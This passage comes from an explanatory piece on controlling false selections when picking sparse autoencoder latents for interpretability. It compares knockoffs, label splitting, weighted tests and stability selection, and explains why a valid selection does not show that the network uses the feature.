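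Enkhbayar writes that the method needs more examples than latents to estimate the covariances, which is why the study kept only 512 latents. Estimating covariances doesn't require labels, so a researcher could run the SAE on many similar unlabelled texts and save the labelled ones for the fit. This would make larger sets of latents practical, and a prior based on the latents' automated labels could then order them. No published study appears to have used knockoffs with a prior on SAE latents.

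### Splitting the labels

Another way to get a guarantee is to select features with one part of the labels and test them with the other. The researcher can use any prior in the first part, tune the trust exponent and rewrite the prompts, because none of this affects the second part. If ten latents are selected on the first part, an ordinary regression on the second part gives a p-value for each latent, controlling for the other nine. Guo and colleagues separated their data this way, using 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 to measure the effects of interventions.

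The loss of power is large when labels are few. The table uses the earlier example of 100 labels and 16,000 independent latents, one of which has a true correlation of 0.3 with the label. Each method keeps the chance of any false selection at 5 per cent, a stricter limit than the earlier threshold, which allowed almost one false selection on average.

| Method | Approximate chance of finding the latent |
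|---|---|
| Test all latents with equal weights | 5% |
| Weighted tests, latent among 160 favoured ones | 23% |
| Weighted tests, latent not among them | 4% |
| Choose ten latents with 50 labels, test them with the other 50 | 2% |
| Choose ten latents from the prior alone, test them with all 100 labels | 60% if it is among the ten, otherwise 0% |

The weights are 50.5 for the favoured latents and 0.5 for the others. Splitting does worst because 50 labels are too few either to get the latent into the top ten or to confirm it afterwards. With 1,024 labels, the same split would find it almost every time. A prior formed without the labels can replace the first half of the split in choosing the ten latents, leaving every label for testing. But if the prior leaves the latent out of the ten, testing can't recover it, as with any hard filter.

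Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that appear in at least a share π of them, for some π above one half. If each fit selects r of p features on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

r²/((2π − 1)p)

With r = 16, p = 16,000 and π = 0.6, the limit is 0.08. This limit holds if each fit does at least as well as random guessing and all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected. Near-copies of a relevant latent violate the second condition because they are selected far more often than unrelated latents.

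Unequal penalty factors break it too. Suppose a strong prior makes the fits select only from 160 favoured latents, all irrelevant. The formula then applies with p = 160, and the limit rises from 0.08 to 8. So a bad prior can weaken stability selection's guarantee, whereas in weighted tests and knockoffs it can only reduce power.

Having few labels is a problem here too. In the example above, the relevant latent would rank among the top 16 in only about 12 per cent of the random halves on average, far below the required 60 per cent. Two near-copies can also both miss this threshold if each appears in about half of the fits.

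### Why model reuse remains

These guarantees cover chance errors in the relation between features and labels. They do not protect against model reuse, because an error shared by the prior and the confirming evidence is not a chance error and recurs in every sample. All of these procedures would still select the apparent neuron for Canada if most of the hockey players on the list were Canadian. If no other neuron carried the same information, selecting it would also be correct under knockoffs, because it would help to predict the label given the other neurons.

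A valid selection doesn't establish that the network uses the feature either. Enkhbayar describes the selected latents as genuine computational features, but says in the paper's limitations section that latents associated with the task may not be causally important. Guo and colleagues cite the study as an example of controlling selection errors without testing the effect of an intervention.

They also give an example in which a latent predicts the output but does not affect it. Suppose two latents are equal on every natural text and the network's output depends only on the second. A weighted test of each latent could correctly select both. A probe on the first would predict that raising it by one unit raises the output by one unit, but editing that latent alone would not change the output.
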